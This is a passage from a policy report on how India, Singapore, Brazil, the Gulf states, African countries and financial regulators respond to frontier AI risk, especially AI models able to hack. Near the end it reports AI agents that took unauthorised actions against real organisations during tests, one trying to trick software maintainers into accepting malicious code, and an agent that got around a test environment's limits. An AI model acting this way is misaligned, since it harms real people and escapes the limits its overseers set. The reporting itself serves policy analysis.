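Two weeks later he said that the risks of AI had crossed a threshold that called for legislation (Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* (2026)). By 6 December the ministry had still not published the consultation paper, a delay it blamed on developments in advanced models (Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026)). That is a fair reason for a short delay but not for an indefinite one, because the models will keep developing.

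Nobody outside the government knows yet whether the law will cover frontier models. An official told Aryan in April that the rules would apply to every company that offers AI tools in India, including the developers of language models. India could probably enforce such rules better than most middle powers could. It accounted for 5.8% of Anthropic's customer base in 2025, and the company has since opened an office in Bengaluru. But a law that covered deepfakes, skills and safety together could easily end up with detailed duties on deepfakes and only a short statement of aims on safety.

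### Indian answers to the September call

Vaishnaw's remarks on 23 October are the closest India has come to an official answer to Amodei. EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) reports that he urged the three or four leading AI countries to agree on shared principles for evaluating the technology, and that he wanted human oversight of AI systems and their uses. He did not call for a slowdown. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) thought India had more immediate concerns, since it was not advancing the frontier and still had to spread AI and manage the consequences.

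Some Indian business figures dismissed the warnings. Vishal Sikka, a former chief executive of Infosys, called the idea that AI would end humanity "nonsense" and wondered why people in elite laboratories were saying it (Business Today's *'AI ending humanity is nonsense'* (2026)). *'When You Say AI Is Going To End Humanity...'*, an interview by Warrier (2026), contains a more specific objection, that a long series of decisions has to come before an AI can affect the real world. This was a good argument about chatbots, but it is weaker about agents because a developer that gives an agent tools and an internet connection has made most of those decisions in advance.

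Indian newspapers also published writers who thought the government was neglecting the danger. Business Standard's *Ahimsa against extinction* (2026), whose title uses the Indian word for non-violence, argued that India can't be a bystander to superintelligence. In the Hindustan Times, *Heed Amodei and Altman, frame AI regulations now* (2026) called for immediate rules, and *The door is open* (2026) urged the government to use legislation to shape AI safety at home and set an example for other emerging economies.

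Mithun MK (2026), in *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not*, made the most detailed case, saying India should argue for a temporary pause that outsiders could verify. He wanted independent evaluators inside the companies and agreed capability levels that would trigger more tests or a halt. India had just hosted the leaders of the BRICS group of large emerging economies, which includes China, and their declaration recognised AI's risks without proposing any restraint on frontier development. Mithun based his argument on incidents rather than predictions of extinction, which he thought no government should base policy on. For example, he cited three incidents that Anthropic found when it reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. In each, its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations.

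Three intrusions in 141,006 tests is about one in 47,000. Even at that low rate, real intrusions will occur because developers run tests by the hundred thousand, and a more capable model could do more damage in each one. Mithun is also right that countries without laboratories should have a say before they absorb the disruption. He is less convincing on why American and Chinese companies would listen to India. They would have more reason to if India made good behaviour a condition of selling there.

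### Singapore's voluntary tests

Singapore relies on voluntary frameworks, software for testing AI, and meetings of experts. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates and promotes the digital industry, published a general framework for AI in 2019 and one for generative AI in 2024. The government will pass a binding rule when it sees a specific harm. In 2024, for instance, Parliament banned deepfakes of candidates during elections. Singapore has not placed any comparable duty on developers of frontier models.

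The testing tools help companies follow the advice. IMDA launched AI Verify in 2022 to help a company check its AI system against principles such as fairness and transparency. Project Moonshot, which followed in 2024, does this for language models. It puts sets of standard questions to a model, scores the answers, and helps testers attack the model's safeguards. The company can fix what it finds and show the results to customers. Both tools are free and open-source, and a foundation with members such as Google, Microsoft and IBM supports their development.

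These tools are useful to a bank that wants to check whether its chatbot leaks customers' data. They are much less useful for testing whether a frontier model could help a novice build a weapon, because such tests require specialists and often secret knowledge.

Singapore's government made the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University its AI safety institute in 2024. The institute studies how to test models, build them more safely and verify AI-made content. It has no power over developers, but it has become good at organising tests with other countries' institutes. In one exercise, published in 2025, institutes checked the safeguards of two open-weight models in ten languages, including Malay, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. A later round tested agents, with Singapore leading the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and Britain's AISI leading the work on hacking.

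### Singapore's framework for AI agents

In January 2026 IMDA published a framework for organisations that use AI agents, about four months before China's guidelines on the same subject. It has four parts:

1. **Limit the risk in advance.** The organisation chooses suitable tasks and gives the agent only the tools, data and independence that it needs for them.
2. **Keep people accountable.** It decides who is responsible for what, and at which points a person must approve the agent's next step.
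3. **Add technical controls.** It tests the agent before use, introduces it gradually and monitors it afterwards.
4. **Prepare the users.** It tells people what the agent can do and trains them to work with it.

A travel company might let an agent look up bookings and draft refunds, but give it no access to payroll and require an employee to approve any payment above a certain sum. If the agent misread a customer's message, the damage would be small and somebody would probably notice. IMDA also warns that people come to trust a system that is usually right and stop checking it, so an organisation has to find out whether its approvals still catch mistakes.

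This is good advice, and companies may well follow it without a law because it is free and practical. But, like the Chinese guidelines of July 2026, it is written for organisations that use agents, such as the travel company, which can't test in depth how good the underlying model is at breaking out of limits.

### The Singapore Consensus

Singapore's main contribution on catastrophic risk came from a conference in April 2025. More than 100 participants from 11 countries discussed which research on AI safety mattered most, and the *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* followed in May. It divides the work into three areas:

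- **Risk assessment** is about measuring how likely and how severe a harm is. Researchers need better tests for dangerous abilities, and ways to know how far to trust the results.
- **Development** is about building systems that are safe from the start. Developers have to specify what they want a system to do, train it to do that, and verify that they succeeded.
- **Control** is about what happens once a system is running. This covers monitoring, ways to intervene or switch the system off, and methods that would still work on an AI that was trying to get around them.

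The areas are meant to back each other up. If a test misses a dangerous ability, training may still keep the model from using it, and if training fails too, monitoring may catch the attempt.

Attendees included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and academics from MIT, Stanford, Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Xue Lan and Zhang Yaqin helped plan the event. Participants took part as experts, so the document does not commit their employers or governments.

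The participants agreed on what to study, which is much easier than agreeing on how dangerous AI is or who should slow down. The subject was still a clever choice, because rival laboratories can share a method for detecting a deceptive model for the same reason aircraft makers share information about crashes, which is that an accident harms them all. But some safety research also makes models more useful, and companies will want to keep that research to themselves.

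### Who takes part in the two debates

Ministers and officials run India's main committees, which regularly include people from the technology industry. The committee that wrote the guidelines included Debjani Ghosh, a former president of Nasscom, and Sharad Sharma, a co-founder of the software industry group iSPIRT. Another member, Amlan Mohanty, became Anthropic's head of policy in India in April 2026. India is now drafting a law that could bind Anthropic, though, as with Matt Clifford in Britain, the move doesn't discredit the earlier work. Nasscom's members mostly build services on other companies' models, so they have more to say about skills and liability than about what happens inside frontier laboratories.

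Singapore has far fewer people to draw on than India and makes up for it by inviting foreigners. It has good relations with both the United States and China, so researchers from either country can go there without seeming to take sides. This gives a country of about six million people more influence over the science than its size would suggest. It has little influence over decisions, though, because the visitors return to companies and governments that can ignore what they agreed.

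Singapore's view of the September call is less clear than India's. Its past work fits the parts of Amodei's plan on outside evaluators and checking what developers do, and a slower pace would give the research in the Consensus time to catch up. Its financial interests are mixed. GIC, which invests the government's reserves, co-led a $30 billion investment in Anthropic in February 2026, so it gains if the company grows quickly and loses heavily if the company causes a disaster. Most of Singapore's large companies buy AI models rather than train them, so a delay at the frontier would hurt them less than it would a laboratory.

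### Do access and safety compete?

Subsidised computing is at the centre of India's access policy. In July the government reported that it had approved 9.3 million GPU-hours for 237 projects. Nvidia's H100, a leading chip of recent years, performs around 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. If all those hours were used on H100s to train a single model, the total would be about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations (9.3 million × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10¹⁴), roughly an eighth of the threshold in Korea's law. In reality the hours are divided among hundreds of projects.

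India's computing subsidy does almost nothing to speed up the development of a dangerous new frontier model. It could help someone misuse an existing one, since removing the safeguards from an open-weight model takes very little computing power. India could address this risk by checking who gets the chips and asking larger projects to test their models for dangerous abilities. Ravindran and colleagues noted that developers need computing power for safety tests, and the subsidized chips would be suitable. Providing access and testing for safety compete only for money and officials' time, and the tests would take a small share of either.

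Singapore's tests in ten languages serve both aims. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English but answers it in Telugu is a poor product for the more than 80 million Telugu speakers, most of whom live in India. It is also a security risk for everyone else, because an attacker anywhere can translate the request. Making AI behave properly in Asian languages therefore fixes weaknesses that testers in London or San Francisco might miss.

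India can't have access to the most capable models without the risk. Anthropic believes that Washington ordered the June cut-off because of a technique for getting around the models' safeguards and making them find flaws in software. That ability would be useful both to an Indian bank protecting its systems and to a criminal attacking them. American officials would have less reason to cut India off if its institute could test such models and its companies could show that they guard the models well.

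## How have Brazil, the Gulf states and Africa responded?

Brazil's Congress has been working since 2023 on a bill that would place duties on developers of powerful general-purpose models, but has not passed it. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have little binding law on AI, and their state funds own stakes in the companies that such laws would regulate. Kenya and Nigeria are drafting strict duties for AI providers. Some African and Latin American researchers object that richer countries chose which AI dangers the world should worry about.

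### Brazil's bill is not yet law

Brazil has not passed an AI law, though some accounts say it has. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece that the Geneva Centre for Security Policy republished that July, groups Brazil with South Korea, which does have an AI law, as countries that "have passed laws".

Brazil's Senate approved the AI bill on 10 December 2024, with four senators recorded as opposed, and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies on 17 March 2025 (Senado Federal, *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*, 2023). The Senate's record marks proceedings as closed because the Senate had finished its part. The Chamber must still approve the bill. If it makes changes, the bill returns to the Senate before the president can sign it.

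The Chamber has been slow. Its speaker, Hugo Motta, created a special committee in April 2025, with members from both the governing Workers' Party and former president Jair Bolsonaro's Liberal Party (Câmara dos Deputados, *Ato da Presidência*, 2025). The committee held 12 public hearings between May and September, according to the research group Data Privacy Brasil (2025), but ended the year without a vote (Correio Braziliense, *IA pode gerar novo embate entre os Poderes*, 2025). In June 2026 Motta said that the committee's rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, was still writing his report. Motta also wanted an agreement with the Senate before a vote (O Dia, *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana e condiciona a alinhamento*, 2026). A month later Congress postponed the vote until after the October elections (Startupi, *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo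 legal*, 2026).

Brazil's AI bill was still in the Chamber of Deputies on 5 November, according to *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (Caldero, 2026). On 3 December the Chamber passed a separate bill on competition in digital markets (Brasil de Fato, *Câmara aprova projeto para regular concorrência em mercados digitais*, 2026). Another bill, on the rights of AI consumers, had cleared one committee in June (TeleSíntese, *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA*, 2026).

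The Chamber's rules allow bills from the Senate to carry over after an election, so the AI bill need not lapse as Canada's did. The deputies elected in October take their seats in February 2027 and can continue work on the bill, probably in a new committee.

### What the Brazilian bill would require

The Senate's version sorts AI systems by their effect on human life and fundamental rights, as Brasil de Fato (2024) explained when it passed. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring by the state, and regulates high-risk ones, such as software that screens job applicants. Developers of general-purpose and generative AI would have to make a preliminary assessment of their system's risks. If they found "systemic risk", they would have further duties before selling the system:

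1. describe the model;
2. document the tests they ran to find and manage foreseeable risks;
3. document the risks that they could not remove;
4. train only on data that they collected and handled lawfully, and publish a summary of it;
5. give the companies that build on the model clear technical instructions.

Most of these duties concern paperwork. They would give officials and customers much more information, but developers would choose their own tests, and large developers could probably reuse documents already written for European regulators.

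The bill has no compute threshold, so it avoids Korea's problem of a number that soon goes out of date. It defines systemic risk by a system's possible harm to individual and social rights, which makes it hard to predict when the duty will apply. A regulator could fairly apply that definition to a model that helps a novice make a pathogen, because the model threatens the right to life, but also to a chatbot that spreads prejudice.

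The penalties are serious for a middle power. A company could pay up to 50 million reais (about $9 million) for each violation, and the authorities could suspend a system's development or supply. But the Senate's text exempts testing and research on systems that the developer has not put on the market, so its main duties would not have applied to OpenAI's escaped agents. The Chamber could still narrow that exemption or weaken the rest of the bill.

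### Who argues over it in Brazil

Legislators, industry and digital rights groups dominate the Brazilian debate, and most of them have focused on issues other than runaway AI. Copyright is one of the main disputes. Caldero notes that the bill would make developers pay rights holders, a large cost for any company that trains on Brazilian news or music. Employers also worry about how burdensome the rules would be. A commentary in Jornal Empresas & Negócios (2026), a São Paulo business newspaper, warned that a law meant to make the rules predictable could make them less so.

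Brazil's Congress has also heard from foreign companies. According to the Senate's record, five people spoke at a session on self-regulation in September 2024. Two came from organisations in Washington, one of them a trade association for large technology companies. Brazil's national confederation of industry also sent a speaker. When the Chamber of Deputies began its own hearings, deputies proposed inviting the confederation again, along with the software companies' association, according to requests published by Capital Digital (2025).

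Civil society groups had asked for a wider range of voices. ITS Rio (2024), a technology policy institute, wrote that Congress had allowed participation but little diversity, and contrasted this with the broad consultations behind Brazil's internet and data protection laws. Coalizão Direitos na Rede, an alliance of digital rights groups, supported regulation mainly because it feared AI would deepen existing discrimination and spread racist and colonial perspectives (*Nota Técnica • Projeto de Lei N° 2338/2023*, 2023).

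While Brazil's Congress debated AI legislation, the National Council of Justice regulated the use of AI in courts in 2025, and the electoral court imposed strict requirements for the 2026 campaign. Both acted quickly because they had authority over the people concerned and a clear harm to prevent. No Brazilian body has comparable authority over the training of frontier models. The government has proposed a national system of AI regulators in a companion bill, partly because only the president can propose new functions for federal agencies under the constitution.

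Chile is working on a similar law. In October 2025, its Chamber of Deputies passed a bill that bans some uses of AI and regulates others according to risk, and sent it to the Senate. Like most of Brazil's bill, it deals mainly with how people use AI. Chile also coordinates Latam-GPT, a regional language model adapted from one of Meta's, so its researchers have some experience developing models as well as buying them.

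### The Gulf states as owners and regulators

The UAE and Saudi Arabia have money, energy and land, which frontier developers need in large quantities. MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed fund, has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign fund, invested $3 billion in xAI in early 2026. The technology group G42 is building a data centre for OpenAI in Abu Dhabi, on a campus that could eventually draw five gigawatts, about the output of five large nuclear reactors.

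The Gulf states could be more effective regulators than most middle powers because they can offer AI developers capital and a place to train models. They could make safety tests a condition of training on their territory, as Australia's parliamentary committee has proposed. As investors, they can also ask questions in private that a foreign ministry can't. In a July 2025 message to Anthropic's staff that leaked to *Wired*, Dario Amodei said he was uneasy about the influence Gulf investors might gain through the promise of more money, but that it would be very hard to stay at the frontier without their capital.

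The Gulf states' investments give them an interest in rapid AI growth. A fund that owns shares in three competing laboratories gains when all three grow quickly. In the UAE, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed is the national security adviser and also chairs G42, MGX and the Abu Dhabi council that oversees AI policy. In Saudi Arabia, the crown prince chairs Humain, and the state's data and AI authority reports to him as prime minister. Neither country has an elected parliament with the power to make laws, and both restrict independent campaign groups. If officials were lenient towards a partly state-owned company, nobody in the country could easily challenge them.

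GCSP credits the UAE with publishing a frontier-risk framework, but the only Emirati document that it describes is G42's, which is a company policy. The rules that apply in the UAE differ a good deal in force:

| Rule | What it covers | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| The government's AI charter (2024) | Twelve principles, including safety, privacy and human oversight | Nobody |
| Seoul commitments, signed by G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (2024) | A promise to publish a frontier safety framework and follow it | Nobody |
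| G42's framework (2025) | Tests for dangerous abilities, with safeguards to match | G42 itself |
| Data rules of Dubai's financial centre (2023) | Personal data handled by autonomous systems | The centre's data protection commissioner, for firms based there |
| US export licences | Security and use of advanced American chips | The US government |

G42's framework concentrates on biological threats and hacking. The company promises to test whether a model has reached set levels of ability in these fields. Each level requires stronger safeguards on the model's use and stronger protection for its weights. G42 says it will restrict the model's release if it can't provide the safeguards, and pause further development if it can't protect the weights. An internal board decides whether the company has met these conditions.

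On paper, this is stricter than Korean or Japanese law, neither of which requires a developer to stop. But the framework is voluntary, and G42 could rewrite it at any time. There has also been little to test under it. The largest Emirati model of the early boom, the Technology Innovation Institute's Falcon 180B, took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train (6 × 180 billion parameters × 3.5 trillion tokens), about 4% of Korea's threshold. The institute published the model's weights in 2023 and appears to be one of the companies that signed at Seoul without publishing a framework.

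G42's strictest obligations come from the US government. When it approved sales of advanced chips to G42 and Humain in November 2025, it attached security and reporting conditions, and it can refuse later shipments if either company breaks them. The conditions mostly protect the chips from theft and Chinese use. They could also improve safety by making it harder to steal model weights from the servers, but they don't require anyone to test what the models can do.

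Saudi Arabia has relied mainly on guidance from its data and AI authority, which published ethics principles in 2023 and advice on generative AI in 2024. A 2025 draft law could reduce the state's power over frontier developers. It would allow "data embassies", data centres on Saudi soil that operate under another country's law. These would appeal to foreign customers because Saudi officials could not easily seize their data, but officials would also find it harder to inspect models being trained there.

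### Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa

African governments have more often treated AI as a means of development than as a threat, but some of their draft laws are demanding. Schwab and colleagues judge the duties that Kenya and Nigeria propose for AI providers to be among the strictest in the twenty jurisdictions they studied. Kenya proposes these duties even though it has relatively little power over developers. It scored lowest of the twenty on a combined measure of economic, military and diplomatic weight and role in AI governance.

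Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill of 2026 would create an AI commissioner and sort systems by risk. Providers of high-risk systems would have to assess each system's dangers before anyone uses it, keep records for the commissioner and make sure humans can oversee the results. A hospital that bought an American diagnostic system could then expect its supplier to explain how the system was tested and where it fails.

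Nigeria has put its AI rules in a broader bill on the digital economy. Providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in finance or public administration, would have to submit a yearly assessment of the risks and what they had done about them. Regulators could demand information and restrict systems they thought unsafe. The proposed fines are up to 10 million naira (about $7,000) or 2% of a company's revenue in Nigeria. These would matter to a large foreign developer only if it earned a lot there.

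Neither bill was law when Schwab and colleagues finished collecting data at the end of July. Both would apply to some foreign companies. But their strongest duties depend on how people use a system, so a frontier laboratory might leave most of the compliance work to the local business that built a product on its model. That business is also easier to locate and fine than the laboratory.

A 2023 Kenyan bill, drafted by a society of robotics specialists, would have made people who work in AI register with a professional body. Developers and start-ups helped to stall it by complaining that it would keep newcomers out. Small African companies such as South Africa's Lelapa AI, which builds models for African languages, have reason to fear rules that only companies as large as Google could afford to follow. They could much more easily support strict rules for frontier models, since they don't train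 any.

South Africa's government published a draft national AI policy for comment in April 2026 and withdrew it the same month. Journalists had found that its references included academic articles that did not exist, and the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, accepted that an AI tool had probably invented them. The draft had proposed several new bodies, including a national AI commission and a regulator. Officials' failure to check the AI's work weakened the case for giving the state oversight of other people's use of AI. But Malatsi withdrew the draft because of the false references, not because the proposals had failed or companies had objected, so the proposals may well return.

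### Who decided which risks matter?

Many researchers in Africa and Latin America think the debate about frontier risk began without them. In March 2023, the same month as the open letter proposing a pause, Latin American researchers meeting in Montevideo signed a declaration asking that AI suit the region's needs and values. Chinasa Okolo and Mubarak Raji, whose work Schwab and colleagues discuss, document how international AI governance has marginalized the priorities of poorer countries. They see national and regional strategies as the most promising way to correct this.

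Eleven countries from outside the Council of Europe helped negotiate its AI convention, the first binding treaty on AI. Five were Latin American and none was African. Cameroon and Ghana joined the committee responsible for the convention only in 2025, as observers, after the text was final.

The complaint is also about which harms count. Kenyan workers earned less than $2 an hour labelling violent and sexual text for OpenAI, to help train ChatGPT to avoid it. In 2023 some of them petitioned Kenya's parliament to investigate, saying the work had damaged their mental health. By their account, a frontier developer had harmed them before most legislators had heard of the company. A government with few officials may reasonably give priority to such harms, and to securing access to computing power and models that work in local languages.

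The usual reply is that frontier risks affect these countries too. An engineered pathogen would cross borders, and African states, which waited longest for Covid vaccines, would probably wait longest again. Agents that break out of a test, as in the attack on Australia's Medicare site, could hit a country whether or not it took part in the debate. In Kenya, where much of the population pays for things through one mobile money service, a successful attack on that service could stop a large part of the economy.

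Some African researchers also make this reply. In 2023 Cecil Abungu, Michelle Malonza and Sumaya Nur Adan observed that research on governing catastrophic AI risk concentrated almost entirely on the United States, China and Europe. They argued that countries of the global south could be quite consequential, partly because of the roles they have played in other international rules. They share the complaint about exclusion, but they want a part in decisions about frontier risk rather than a shift to a different subject.

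That seems the stronger position, because the two sets of concerns overlap more than the argument implies. Schwab and colleagues give the example of sexual images of children. Whether a model can produce them depends on the data its developer chose and how the developer trained it to refuse, but victims may live anywhere the model is available. A duty to test models before release would help prevent this harm as well as catastrophic ones.

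The reply is much weaker on the question of who decides. Even if a danger threatens Nigeria, Nigerians might not choose Amodei's remedy. A slower pace might delay a cheap AI medical assistant in a district with one doctor, and the people there would have had no say in the delay. They might still accept it if someone showed them good evidence of the danger. Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria help judge that evidence through the *International AI Safety Report*, but they have no part in deciding when a developer should stop.

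## How did governments respond to AI that can hack?

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company did not sell it to the public. Within weeks, finance ministers and bank supervisors, who had mostly left frontier AI to technology ministries, were holding meetings about it. Most of their measures were meant to protect the possible victims of an attack, and very few placed any duty on the companies that build such models.

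### Why hacking came first

Governments treated AI hacking as urgent before they did biological weapons or loss of control, partly because they could check the claims about it. If a model finds a flaw in a payment system, the bank's engineers can reproduce the attack and repair the code, but nobody can safely run the equivalent test with a pathogen. Most countries also had officials with power over the likely targets. A bank supervisor who has no authority over Anthropic can still press a bank to update its software. The same ability also helps defenders, so governments could ask for access to it.

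Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, said banks worried first because finance can't work without cross-border transactions and most criminals who misused an AI model that can hack would be after money (Financial Services Agency, *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki, Minister of Finance*, 2026). The Next Web's *Canada’s banking regulator named Claude Mythos in a warning to banks* adds that banks run some of the oldest software of any industry. Banks usually patch that software on the assumption that attackers need days or weeks to exploit a new flaw.

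### Who received Mythos

Anthropic gave the model only to members of its Project Glasswing programme, so that they could fix their software before attackers had similar tools. *Claude Project Glasswing* lists only American launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase. More than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use.

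By June the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and the company was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. It chose organisations whose code many others rely on, and estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect over 100 million people. This is a sensible way to ration access, and it also helps countries with no members, since a repaired program is safer wherever people install the update. But a tax system that one small country runs on its own code would be a low priority for access.

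Anthropic kept the restrictions because it had not yet built safeguards that could block attackers without blocking defenders. It expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months and thought they might release them without such safeguards.

### What AISI measured

Britain's AISI had access to Mythos Preview from the start and published its results. In some of its tests, a model must break into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of data. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts at the expert-level tests, which no model could complete before April 2025, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

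AISI also builds "ranges", simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16.

| Results published | Model | Range | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
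| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower (industrial systems) | None |
| May 2026 | Newer version of Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Newer version of Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed runs |
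| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

The May figures come from *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). The improvement since April could be partly luck, because each result is based on only ten attempts. The first two ranges were also easier than many real networks, because they had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them.

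Zero Energy, which AISI intended as a harder test, has stronger security and no deliberately planted weakness (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest attack took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). Its median attack took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Henry de Zoete, who runs AISI, said they had expected the test "to hold for a lot longer".

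AISI switched off the models' safeguards for the tests, so the results show what an attacker could do after getting past the safeguards or stealing a copy of a model. An ordinary customer could do much less. Constantin also mentions a misconfiguration in the testing. Even so, AISI thought the results supported OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for hacking. OpenAI uses that rating for a model that can, for example, plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a goal.

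AISI may soon struggle to build tests fast enough. It spent five months building one test range, Zero Energy. In February it had estimated that models' hacking ability was doubling every 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

### Requests for access

Canada, Japan and other governments sought access to Anthropic's Mythos to protect their financial systems, according to Crawford, Van Oosterom and colleagues in *Carney's Middle Powers Race to Thwart US-China Dominance of AI* (2026). British banks had an easier time getting access. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026) reported that by 16 April Anthropic was planning to provide it within a week.

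Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, met Anthropic executives on 14 April. He told The Logic that he left the meeting confident in the government's own safety measures. On 2 June, he confirmed that Canada had access to Anthropic's Mythos model through its Centre for Cyber Security. BetaKit quoted him as saying that the model would help the country's defenders to "test systems responsibly" and protect government services and critical infrastructure. The Next Web reported that it was unclear whether any Canadian bank also had access, and none of those asked would say.

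Japan requested access to Mythos through the US Treasury. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met Japan's three largest banks when he visited Tokyo on 12 May, and the American side signalled that it would look favourably on giving them access, according to the Jiji Press report *Japan Megabanks Seek Access to Mythos AI Model*. Bessent told Katayama that access would take about two weeks. Three weeks later she announced that the government and some financial institutions had access, and that work with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was already under way.

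Katayama said that the contracts were between private companies, but she thanked the American government for keeping its promise. She thought the request had probably been difficult for Washington because it touched on defence and classified information. Japan is a close military ally of the United States, and its banks do a lot of business with the country. A country without either advantage would have found it harder to get the same favour.

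### Warnings to banks and businesses

The first official warnings came from Washington. Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called in the heads of large banks on 7 April, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Canadian banks and regulators also met that month. The governor of the Bank of Canada, Tiff Macklem, said that countries had to work out how to manage such models "on an ongoing basis", and the finance minister called Mythos a "test case" for governments (Lord, *World must grapple with AI risks*, 2026).

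Canada's bank supervisor, OSFI, emailed banks and insurers on 29 April. It warned that models such as Mythos left much less time to deal with flaws, and it suggested "sound practices" for working faster. The government blacked out parts of the email before releasing it, so OSFI's full advice isn't public. The Next Web reports similar concern at the Bank of England. Australia's financial markets regulator, ASIC, confirmed it was watching Mythos.

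In June the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, told organisations everywhere to strengthen their defences. They said, "The timeline is not years, it is months" (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026) followed with its own appeal to Canadian organisations on 24 June.

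In September software makers were releasing patches at record rates, but nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks, according to Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. By 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had observed "a marked rise" in attacks using AI since September. The attackers exploited familiar weaknesses, often with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to closed ones (Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

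The warnings were therefore right about the direction of change, though perhaps a little early. Holding Mythos back gave defenders time to make repairs, but the attackers' choice of tools shows that weaker models were enough for criminals to attack organisations that had not made those repairs. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warns that Britain faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

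### What authorities did

Japan organised its financial sector quickly. On 22 April Katayama announced a meeting with the central bank, the three largest banks and the Tokyo Stock Exchange to begin a discussion, according to the Financial Services Agency. Two days later the participants agreed to set up a task force, and Katayama described "a crisis that is already at hand" (Zawya). An executive of Mizuho, one of the three banks, chaired a working group of 36 bodies that first met on 14 May. The group included the Japanese branches of Anthropic and OpenAI, teiss reports.

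The group's job was to develop a shared understanding of the threat, but access to the models mattered more because banks could use them to search their own code. Katayama pointed out that outside suppliers wrote much of that code and would do most of the testing. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi also told ministers to prepare banks, utilities and other critical infrastructure for AI-driven attacks, according to FStech's *Japan megabanks secure access to Anthropic’s restricted AI cybersecurity model*.

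In Canada, the bank supervisor OSFI published a bulletin on generative AI and agents after Reuters asked about its email. OSFI said that it supervises how financial institutions manage the risks of a technology and does not regulate the technology itself. This is normal for a bank supervisor, but Canada had no other regulator to deal with the developer.

Britain used frontier models to repair its own systems in pilots that the Cabinet Office extended in October. Britain's amendment to the cyber security bill would go further than anything in Canada or Japan, because it could give the government power over developers as well as their customers.

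### Agents that acted outside their tests

In the spring, officials had worried about people using AI models to carry out attacks. Over the summer, AI agents attacked real targets without anyone telling them to. OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face in July, and Martin reported in September that models from Google, Anthropic and Meta had also reached real systems during security tests, mostly by basic methods.

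AISI had its own incident in late July while comparing two ranges in 122 runs with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). In the most serious case, an agent tried to trick the maintainers of a public software project into accepting malicious code, but one of them noticed and refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented harm.

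Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Agents using Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of their 43 runs, or about one in five. Anthropic had found a far lower rate when it reviewed its own tests, but the two rates are not really comparable, because AISI also counted failed attempts and had set a very hard task, which mistakes in the instructions sometimes made look impossible. AISI does not yet know how far the agents understood that their targets were real.

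AISI deliberately gave the agents in its July test environment access to the internet, so none of them escaped from the environment. In August, however, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the limits of an AISI test environment, according to The Straits Times. Chinese and American developers therefore face the same problem.

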